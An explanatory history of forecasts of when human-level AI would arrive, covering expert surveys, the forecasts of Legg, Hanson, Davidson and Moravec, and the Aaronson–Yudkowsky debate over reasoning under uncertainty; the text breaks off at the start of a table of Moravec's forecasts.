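The people who declined to answer might have been more sceptical than those who answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and wrote that any discussion of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied by email, and three then answered. Two of the three were highly cited authors, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median. Three answers are too few to show whether the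 bias existed, and the views of some seventy of the most cited authors remain unknown.

There is also some evidence that respondents did not think very hard. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had them select the research approaches most likely to contribute to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and artificial neural networks got 40%. About 18%, or some thirty people, answered that no method would ever contribute. Yet only seven said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%, so about twenty apparently gave a date for something they had just called unachievable.

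Even so, the median respondent in every one of these polls gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by the 2020s, which was only about ten to fifteen years ahead for the later polls. These results do not support the claim that human-level AI was centuries away.

### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, explained the reasoning behind his predictions on his blog each December. In Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written while he was working among neuroscientists at University College London, he recalled that he had predicted human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years. He added that sceptics would deny it had happened when it did. This time he worked out a full probability distribution. The most likely year (the mode) was 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he saw some chance of arrival in the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would lie between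 2018 and 2036.

Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle to human-level AI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could get by with less efficient algorithms.

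Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that it learns from reward through temporal difference learning, a method AI researchers already used, in which a learner keeps correcting its predictions of future reward as new information comes in. Legg took this as a strong hint that reinforcement learning belonged in the design of an AGI, though many people had told him the two were unrelated. He argued that each such hint narrowed the range of designs researchers needed to search.

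He expected the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to be the hardest part. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help, but guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would develop something powerful enough to take its place. He named deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, among the candidates. The whole forecast depends on this guess, for which he offered little evidence beyond his reading of the field. He acknowledged that serious technical problems remained.

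Carl Shulman, who shared the concern about AI risk and had co-written the Singularity Institute's 2010 summary, commented first. He asked whether most people who were as clever as Legg and knew as much about AI and neuroscience would give similar dates. If not, he said, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before putting 90% on an eighteen-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that the sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who knew both fields well and disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought cognitive science was unlikely to help anyone build AGI, but conceded that he hadn't had much exposure to it.

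Shulman was right about the width of the range. If Legg had given equal weight to his own estimate of about 95% for arrival by 2036 and an equally informed colleague's estimate of 10%, his answer would have dropped to about 52%. That would have been too low for confidence in an early date, though it would have given him even less reason to be confident of a late one. Legg seems to have become less certain. When Kruel interviewed him a year or two later, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 for the three probabilities, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival after 2050 or never.

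### Hanson's fractions

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post of August 2012, Hanson instead asked researchers about past progress. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and had just been back to a conference on probability in AI. He estimated that his area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance between where it had stood twenty years earlier and human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

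If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years and keeps the same speed, the full distance takes 20/*f* years, which is 200 years at 10% and 400 at 5%. Twenty of those years had already passed, so human-level ability would arrive between 2192 and 2392. Hanson gave a looser estimate of at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates of progress.

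This was the best quantitative argument for a distant date that anyone made in the period, and the method has advantages. Researchers know more about what their field has done than about what it will do. As AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out, asking about the past should also reduce people's usual optimism about their own projects.

Hanson kept asking people until 2017. Melanie Mitchell estimated progress toward human ability at 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan at 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie at 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar, who worked on robots that grasp objects, said less than 1%. Boi Faltings, who worked on problems that require satisfying many constraints at once, said programs had passed human ability at them twenty years earlier.

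The estimate divides by the fraction, so small differences in a vague impression produce large differences in the date. Cardie's 20% implies 100 years in all, and Dollar's 1% implies at least 2,000. Choosing 5% rather than 10% moves the date by two centuries, yet probably no one could reliably tell the two apart, because there is no scale for measuring the distance to "human-level" language or vision.

 

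Even knowing the exact fraction of the distance covered could lead to a bad forecast if progress speeds up. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years and then doubles its speed every twenty years. It covers another 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods, reaching 75% after eighty years, and finishes during the fifth. That takes less than a century, compared with four centuries at constant speed. Constant speed may also have depended on growing resources. If computing gets ten times cheaper every eight years, a dollar will buy more than 10⁴⁶ times as much after another 372 years, and it is hard to believe that human-level AI needs anything like that much.

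Hanson began to hear reports of acceleration while he was compiling his list. The people he asked in 2012 had noticed none, but Dollar reported some in 2014. In 2015 and 2016, three more researchers, in data analysis, language and robotics, said their fields had sped up within the last five years or less. Two others reported a slowdown.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares the answers Hanson collected with those of 107 machine-learning researchers who were asked similar questions in 2016. To estimate the time left until human-level AI, Asya Bergal, its main author, divided each person's years in the field by the fraction of the distance they thought had been covered in that time, then subtracted the years already spent. Counted from 2020, the median estimate was 372 years for Hanson's sample and 36 years for the 2016 sample.

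Hanson suggested that the difference arose because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Among the 2016 respondents, the median was 142 years for those with that much experience, though there were only eight of them, and 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience. Veterans may have a better sense of how hard the problems are. But if most of the progress was recent, their averages include many slow years from before newcomers joined the field, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating. The samples also covered different subfields, and nobody knows which of these human-level AI requires. A method that gives anything from 24 to 372 years, depending on who is asked, cannot establish that human-level AI is far off.

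### Why expertise was little help

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argued that nobody should have expected AI researchers to be good at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. The first human-level AI is a unique event, and someone who predicts it may wait a whole career without any feedback on the guess.

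Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, as when a studio announces a video game's release date, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Muehlhauser told a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who in the early 1920s ranked three unsolved problems by how soon he expected a proof. Hilbert put the Riemann hypothesis first and Fermat's Last Theorem second, and thought nobody in his audience would live to see the third solved. Mathematicians solved the third within a few years and Fermat's in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

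Forecasters who argue from computing power alone assume that AI can be built through sustained work, without new insights. Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often fail to justify that assumption. The same complaint applies to Hanson's extrapolation, which assumes that steady work will keep producing progress at a fixed speed.

Armstrong and Sotala then examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions the pair classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, so Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

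Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data contained no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Good and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those by other AI researchers. This difference does not show which group was right. The argument about feedback does not depend on these data, so it still stands.

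A few old forecasts can be checked. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. One correctly said 1997, thirteen named earlier years, 28 named later ones (eleven of them 2010 or beyond), and one said never. The participants were building these programs, which had been improving steadily for two decades. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about when machines would have adult human intelligence. Their most common answer, more than fifty years, turned out to be correct. Experts have erred in both directions, so their record doesn't show how to correct their forecasts.

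Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70% or more confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% or more confident that it was more than 100 years away. Legg's forecast conflicts with the first of these limits, and Aaronson's conflicts with the second.

### Near dates without urgency

In early 2009, the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public. A month later, 21 AI researchers gave 2040 as their median date for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Four of them also put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, regardless of who built the machine.

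This is partly because the two groups were made up of different people. The researchers at AGI-09 had chosen to work on general intelligence, while the panel's members were mostly established figures in the wider field, more like the Dartmouth voters of 2006. The panel published no date for human-level AI, so it is impossible to tell how much its members would have disagreed with the polls.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were also established figures. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If it were achieved, their median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years after that. On average, they gave a 60% chance that the long-run effect would be good and an 8% chance that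 it would be "extremely bad", described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe.

Timing may explain some of the contrast. These authors answered in 2013, four years after the panel met, and Selman later said that the mood had changed mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Entering a year in a short online form also takes little effort, and the respondents may not have considered what their answers implied.

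A researcher could also expect human-level AI in 2050 and feel no urgency. That was nearly four decades away, much longer than a research grant lasts and longer than many of the most cited authors had left to work. Müller and Bostrom argued from the same figures that if superintelligence was likely within decades and might well be bad for humanity, people should study its effects "before it is too late". People who agreed on the date could still disagree about how long the preparations would take.

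## Whether an unknown date is a reason to assume a distant one

Aaronson and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive. Aaronson thought this was a reason to work on other things, while Yudkowsky thought it was a reason to prepare. They argued about it in the comments on Aaronson's 2008 essay and again in a recorded conversation the next year.

### The exchange between Aaronson and Yudkowsky

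In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky accused Aaronson of "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He wrote that the problem will feel very hard to someone who does not know how to build AI, and it is easy to mistake that feeling for evidence of when AI will arrive. Physicists know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can say that a clever shortcut is unlikely, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI.

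His examples were flight and atomic energy. He said that each had looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before it arrived, and still did five years before. Aaronson disputed the second example. He thought that physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible, but only for a country that turned itself into a uranium-enrichment factory, as Niels Bohr put it. They could not foresee that the United States would enter the war and do so. Michael Vassar replied that, according to a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, most physicists still thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible in 1939. Aaronson admitted that he did not know what most scientists had believed about flight around 1898.

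Even if Yudkowsky was right about flight and atomic energy, he had chosen two technologies that did arrive. Aaronson mentioned space colonization, which had not. People imagined waves of colonists after the Moon landings, but "stagnation and retreat" followed. Yudkowsky's examples are evidence that experts can overlook a technology that is only a few years away, but they don't show how often a technology that looks distant turns out to be close.

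In 2009 Yudkowsky asked Aaronson to defend his guess of a few thousand years. In MIRI's transcript, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Aaronson pointed to how little progress researchers had made in fifty years. In the 1960s they had treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and they had since learned how hard it was. But he added that "a few thousand years" only meant that his uncertainty was "in the exponent". The wait would be 10ˣ years for some *x* he did not know, so it might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

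Yudkowsky answered that someone who knew nothing about the exponent should expect the wait to last about as long as the work had already taken. Counting from the Dartmouth project of 1956, that meant another fifty or sixty years. Aaronson said he did not mean that every exponent was equally likely. That would be impossible, because equal probabilities for infinitely many exponents cannot add up to 100%. Yudkowsky also admitted that his rule had an odd consequence, because if AI did take another fifty years, then two days before AI arrived, a person following the rule would still expect to wait about a century.

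Yudkowsky then suggested that building intelligence felt extremely hard to Aaronson, so he had picked an equally impressive-sounding number of years rather than estimating one. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson replied. He had given a number because Yudkowsky asked for one and he liked to play games. He was willing to reason with probabilities about limited subjects where he understood the possibilities, but not about everything. Both men agreed that they were fighting a "battle of the priors". A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence in question, and neither man had much evidence that could move the other.

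Aaronson also made a concession that matters more than his figure of thousands of years. Yudkowsky had written about nine people in a basement whose mathematics suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson said that if AI came about that way, nothing in his intuition ruled it out within twenty years. He only presumed that AI would not come about that way, because most technology comes from large, visible efforts. His probability of AI arriving that soon was therefore at least the probability that this presumption was wrong, multiplied by the probability that such a group would succeed within twenty years. He did not give a number for either probability.

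### What uncertainty in the exponent implies

Suppose that someone takes Aaronson's phrase literally and decides that the wait is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 5,000 years. On such a scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. The range covers three of them, so 5 to 50 years, 50 to 500 and 500 to 5,000 each get a third of the probability. The chance of arrival within 20 years is

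log(20/5) / log(5,000/5) = 0.602 / 3, or about 20%.

The median wait is 158 years. A person with these beliefs in 2008 could sincerely have said that AI was probably more than a century away, but would still have had to accept a one-in-five chance that it would arrive by 2028.

Even more uncertainty about the distant future changes this estimate little. If the scale runs to 500,000 years instead of 5,000, the chance within 20 years falls only to 12%. The near end of the scale matters much more. If the scale still ends at 5,000 years but starts at 10 instead of 5, the chance falls to 11%. If it starts at 100 years, as Aaronson's "hundreds of years" suggests, the chance is zero.

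But to start at 100 years, a person has to know that nobody will build human-level AI before then. Aaronson's points about slow progress and "a million little keys" may have been good reasons to expect a long wait, but not knowing the date was no reason to expect one.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The endpoints of that scale are arbitrary. In 2021 Tom Davidson published a more careful way to turn ignorance into probabilities, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had a stake in the answer because it had made AI risk one of its main causes. Davidson asked what chance of AGI by a given year a person should assign if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually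 any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

Davidson started with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at 1/(*n* + 2). Applied to AI, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the work, compares this to guessing that a month-old building will last about another month. The rule leaves out what people already know, such as that buildings usually stand for years.

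Laplace's rule works as if one success and one failure had happened before anyone began to count. Davidson kept the imaginary success and let the number of imaginary failures, *b*, vary. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/(*b* + 1), so

*b* = 1/(first-year chance) − 1.

After *n* years of real failure, the chance that the next year fails too is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). The chance that the next two years both fail is that fraction multiplied by (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and the middle terms cancel. Over *m* years everything cancels except (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* years is whatever remains:

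*m* / (*b* + *n* + *m*).

Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which makes *b* 299. By the end of 2008, 52 years had passed since the end of 1956, so the chance of AGI in the following 20 years was 20/(299 + 52 + 20), or about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other first-year chances, with Laplace's rule in the top row.

| First-year chance | Chance in first 20 years, from 1956 | Chance in 2009–2028, after 52 failures | Chance in 2009–2100 | Median date, as of 2008 |
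|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 27% | 63% | 2061 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 12% | 38% | 2159 |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% | 21% | 2359 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 8% | 3059 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3% | 5059 |

Someone who chose 1 in 300 would have put the median date for AGI in the twenty-fourth century and still given it a 5% chance of arriving within twenty years. In the bottom row, which is close to Aaronson's few thousand years, that chance is under 1%.

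How strongly half a century of failure suggested that AI was far off depended on what a person had expected at the start. For someone who began with Laplace's rule, those years cut the chance of AI within the next twenty years from 95% to 27%. They made almost no difference to anyone who had expected AI to be hard, because fifty years of failure was what that person had expected. A very low probability in 2008 therefore had to come mainly from a belief, held before the work began, that AI would take many centuries, or from specific evidence about the state of AI, which Davidson deliberately left out.

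The starting date matters less than the first-year chance. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the 5% chance to 6%, and counting from 1800 lowers it to 4%. Growth in effort has a larger effect. Davidson treated a 4% annual increase in the number of researchers, typical of a scientific field, as one attempt a year, and an 8% increase as two. The chance for 2009 to 2028 rises to 9% if there are two attempts a year throughout. He also tried counting increases in computing power. In 2021 he combined several such versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

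The estimate therefore depends on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with ambitious scientific goals and past technological changes. Science has often reached such goals within decades. In 1927 nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. He therefore thought a serious field should be given at least a 5% chance of success in its first fifty years, which requires a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,000 or more. To set an upper limit, he counted only two technological changes that had transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Allowing for faster progress in modern times, he concluded that the first-year chance should be no higher than about 1 in 100.

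He called these judgements highly subjective and said that other people would have made different ones. When he made them in 2021, several well-funded laboratories were openly trying to build AGI. He cited this and a recent survey of experts as reasons to class AGI with feasible goals. An equally careful person in 2008 had less of that evidence and might have chosen a lower figure.

The model also assumes that a single success is enough, whereas Aaronson thought many problems had to be solved. Davidson tested this assumption. Under Laplace's rule, a problem that researchers had failed to solve from 1956 to 2020 had a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If AGI required solving three such problems, each independent of the others, the chance of solving all three by then was 0.2³, or 0.8%. This is the best mathematical case for Aaronson's position, but it requires knowing that at least three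 independent problems remain. When Davidson instead assumed that the steps came in sequence and that nobody knew how many were left, the annual chance of success after a few decades was within a factor of two of his simple model's, because only one step might remain.

### The record of failed promises

Critics also had reason to discount early dates because AI researchers had promised too much before. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent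 machine to about 1994. According to MIRI, he wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of such a machine.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, investigated how common such forecasts had been by reading histories of the field and tracing many of the predictions to their original sources. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he concluded that the excitement about human-level AI was real but peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated it.

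One of the most quoted forecasts is Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was discussing how people and machines would divide work, and it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

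Another famous forecast may be an invention. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied this in a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon alone for months. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to 400 years. Muehlhauser could not confirm this, since the earliest such remark he found dates from 1977, when McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years.

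Even when optimism about AI was at its peak, not everyone shared it. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might require a type of computer that did not yet exist. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, attacked the field's methods. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers had rarely answered it, and when they did, they often misrepresented it.

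After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI arriving in the coming decades. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One such program configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues about what would follow if they promised too much again. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contained only three published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power.

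As a former head of MIRI, Muehlhauser had some motive to play down the failures. But he quoted the predictions at length, so readers can check his interpretation. He also cautioned that the collection was small and unrepresentative, because people close to his former institute had assembled it.

The failed promises were a good reason to distrust anyone who was sure that AI would arrive within twenty years, but they are much weaker evidence about when it would arrive. A prediction of AI by 1978 failed because nobody had built AI by 1978, and the 52 years of failure in Davidson's formula already include that fact. Citing the promises as further evidence that AI is distant counts the same years twice. After 1973 most researchers made no such promises, so a critic in 2008 could not fairly describe the field as always promising success in twenty years.

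### Whether the same reasoning justifies worry about anything

A sceptic may reply that anyone can invent a prior for any disaster and then demand attention for it. Aaronson made a version of this objection in 2008, when he listed other world-changing events whose odds he could not judge either.

The objection succeeds against Laplace's rule, which, as Davidson pointed out, gives the same answer for AGI as for a ladder to the Moon. His own method requires a reason for each input, and the reasons differ from case to case. For turning lead into gold, one would start counting much earlier, give more weight to the goal being impossible, and note that hardly anyone is now trying. He also argued that the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious technology scientists are pursuing, should not predict far more breakthroughs than have occurred in recent decades. This limit capped the chance of AGI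 by 2036 at about 9%, though he gave it little weight because it relied on several doubtful assumptions.

An objector quoted in a discussion of *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an online guide to the method, said that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the result "useless". Davidson defended the trials as only a convenient device, and said that other models gave similar answers when he chose their inputs in the same way. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves the inputs as uncertain as before. The 5% for 2008 is best read as what a moderate sceptic might have believed, and a person could defend 1% or 12% just as well. It would be much harder to defend a figure so close to zero that the danger could be ignored, at least without specific evidence about AI.

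What people should do about a 5% chance depends on how much harm AI might cause, what preparation costs and whether it works. Preparing for many other conceivable disasters would fail at least one of these tests. The decision also depends on how much warning people would get. Davidson said his method would be little use for something like a large civilization on Mars, because clear signs would appear long beforehand. Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk with overpopulation on Mars relies on such signs, since people can safely ignore overcrowding there until the first settlers leave.

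Aaronson expected similar warning signs from AI. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that people would first see AI at the level of an ant, then a frog, and so on. Yudkowsky thought that AI had already passed the ant and was heading for the frog. "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" Aaronson asked, and Yudkowsky laughed and said he did not know. If neither of them could tell whether a stage had passed, the stages would be little use as a warning. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen later took up this problem in a working paper for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they tried to predict when AI would "start taxiing to the runway", meaning when people would have a clear idea of how much work was left, rather than when it would take off.

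### Aaronson's reassessment in 2023

In December 2023, people who feared that AI would destroy humanity were ridiculing Aaronson on Twitter for the 2009 conversation. He replied in a blog post, *On being wrong about AI*, that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance that AI might begin to transform civilization within a decade or so, and that he went over the mistake every day. But he also defended part of his earlier view.

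Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky had not foreseen what happened either. Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and Aaronson thought he had been right to doubt that. Progress came instead from making neural networks larger, which neither of them had expected and hardly any experts had predicted. Kurzweil had come closest, but he gave such precise dates for so many things that Aaronson could not believe his method was sound. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he should have predicted this progress, because researchers still could not explain why larger networks worked so well.

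Several specialists who commented on the post agreed. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 the theory had seemed to rule out such progress with any method in the foreseeable future, and that new methods might equally have taken a hundred or a thousand years. He thought that he and his colleagues had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Peter Norvig said he doubted Kurzweil's reasoning but conceded that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own.

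This is a good defence against the charge that Aaronson should have predicted large language models, but a weaker defence of his advice in 2008. To take the danger seriously, he only needed to accept a modest chance that some method would work, even if he didn't know which. His ignorance gave him no grounds to reject that chance.

When Aaronson said that AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, he thought he was being as uncertain as possible. His mistake was that he "placed the burden of proof only on those saying a dramatic change would happen". He wrote that most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020, and concluded that people must never use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

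As an example of how easily this happens, he recalled thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts were not already trying it, and supposed they had a good reason he did not know about.

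## Whether missing insight or missing computing power held AI back

One reason an expert might have given Aaronson was that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to build it, however much text or computing power they had. That was the usual view around 2008. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth project, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that most AI researchers thought they needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would arrive. A few researchers thought the main thing missing was computing power. If they were right, the falling price of computers gave at least a rough guide to the date.

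### McCarthy and Moravec

Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied under McCarthy at Stanford University in the 1970s. In a 1988 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec worked on computer vision there and found the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time.

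Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, suggested that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because evolution had produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, yet a film showed an octopus working out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside.

Moravec then compared the PDP-10 with the human visual system. He estimated that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image ten times a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for each one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a clever program could skip some of the work, but a separate estimate from the number of neurons in the brain again gave about a million.

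He thought this gap had distorted the whole field. Researchers spent their time looking for methods efficient enough to run on their machines, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". He compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles. Since "with enough power anything will fly", he argued, it was quicker to get a powerful engine, fly something crude and improve it from experience.

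McCarthy replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, and he thought that existing computers could achieve it with good enough programs. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". McCarthy also rejected the argument that AI should use neural networks because animals do, arguing that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in computing power.

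McCarthy's best objection was that if the PDP-10 was merely slow, it should have been able to do slowly what the brain does quickly. By Moravec's own figures, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would fully process a picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would need only about nine hours. Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate the brute-force solution.

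Nobody demonstrated one, which is good evidence that researchers lacked a working program as well as a fast computer. But the challenge only concerns how long it takes to run a program that somebody already has. Finding the program takes many trials, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture can process fewer than 200 a year. Learning from examples would be slower still, because a single pass through a million pictures would take about 5,000 years. Moravec had anticipated part of this answer in his essay, arguing that faster computers would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest better ones.

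McCarthy continued to believe that missing insight held AI back. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered "No." He still thought that human-level AI might take five years or 500. Three years later he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". His joke about the Einsteins that AI needed exists in several versions. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered three Einsteins and two Newtons, while Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that also includes Maxwells and Faradays.

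McCarthy thought that if a computer needed a great deal of calculation to match a person at some task, its designers did not understand how to do the task efficiently. He believed computer chess had gone wrong in this way, and compared it to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

This is a reasonable view of what science should aim for, but it does not settle when AI will arrive. An ideal program might run on a computer from 1977 and still be much harder to find than an inefficient program that needs a computer a billion times faster. McCarthy came close to saying this in 2004, when he allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how. People worried about losing control of AI considered this the most troubling way for it to arrive.

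### Moravec's estimate

Moravec later made a more careful estimate, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood what the retina computes, and roboticists had written programs that did similar things. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation in three steps.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports whether there is an edge or some motion in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. This makes ten million detections per second.
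2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as intensively, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The third step is the weakest, because nobody knew whether a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The ratio of their sizes is also rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that the brain is at least 30,000 times larger. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and his estimate was ten times lower.

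Moravec offered two checks on his estimate that the brain's computing power is about 100 million MIPS. The first was the chess computer Deep Blue, which played about as well as Kasparov. It examined positions as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check is nearly circular. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio in computers. The agreement is encouraging, but Moravec had assumed the figure of one byte per synapse.

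Moravec's account of his own forecasts shows how they changed.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
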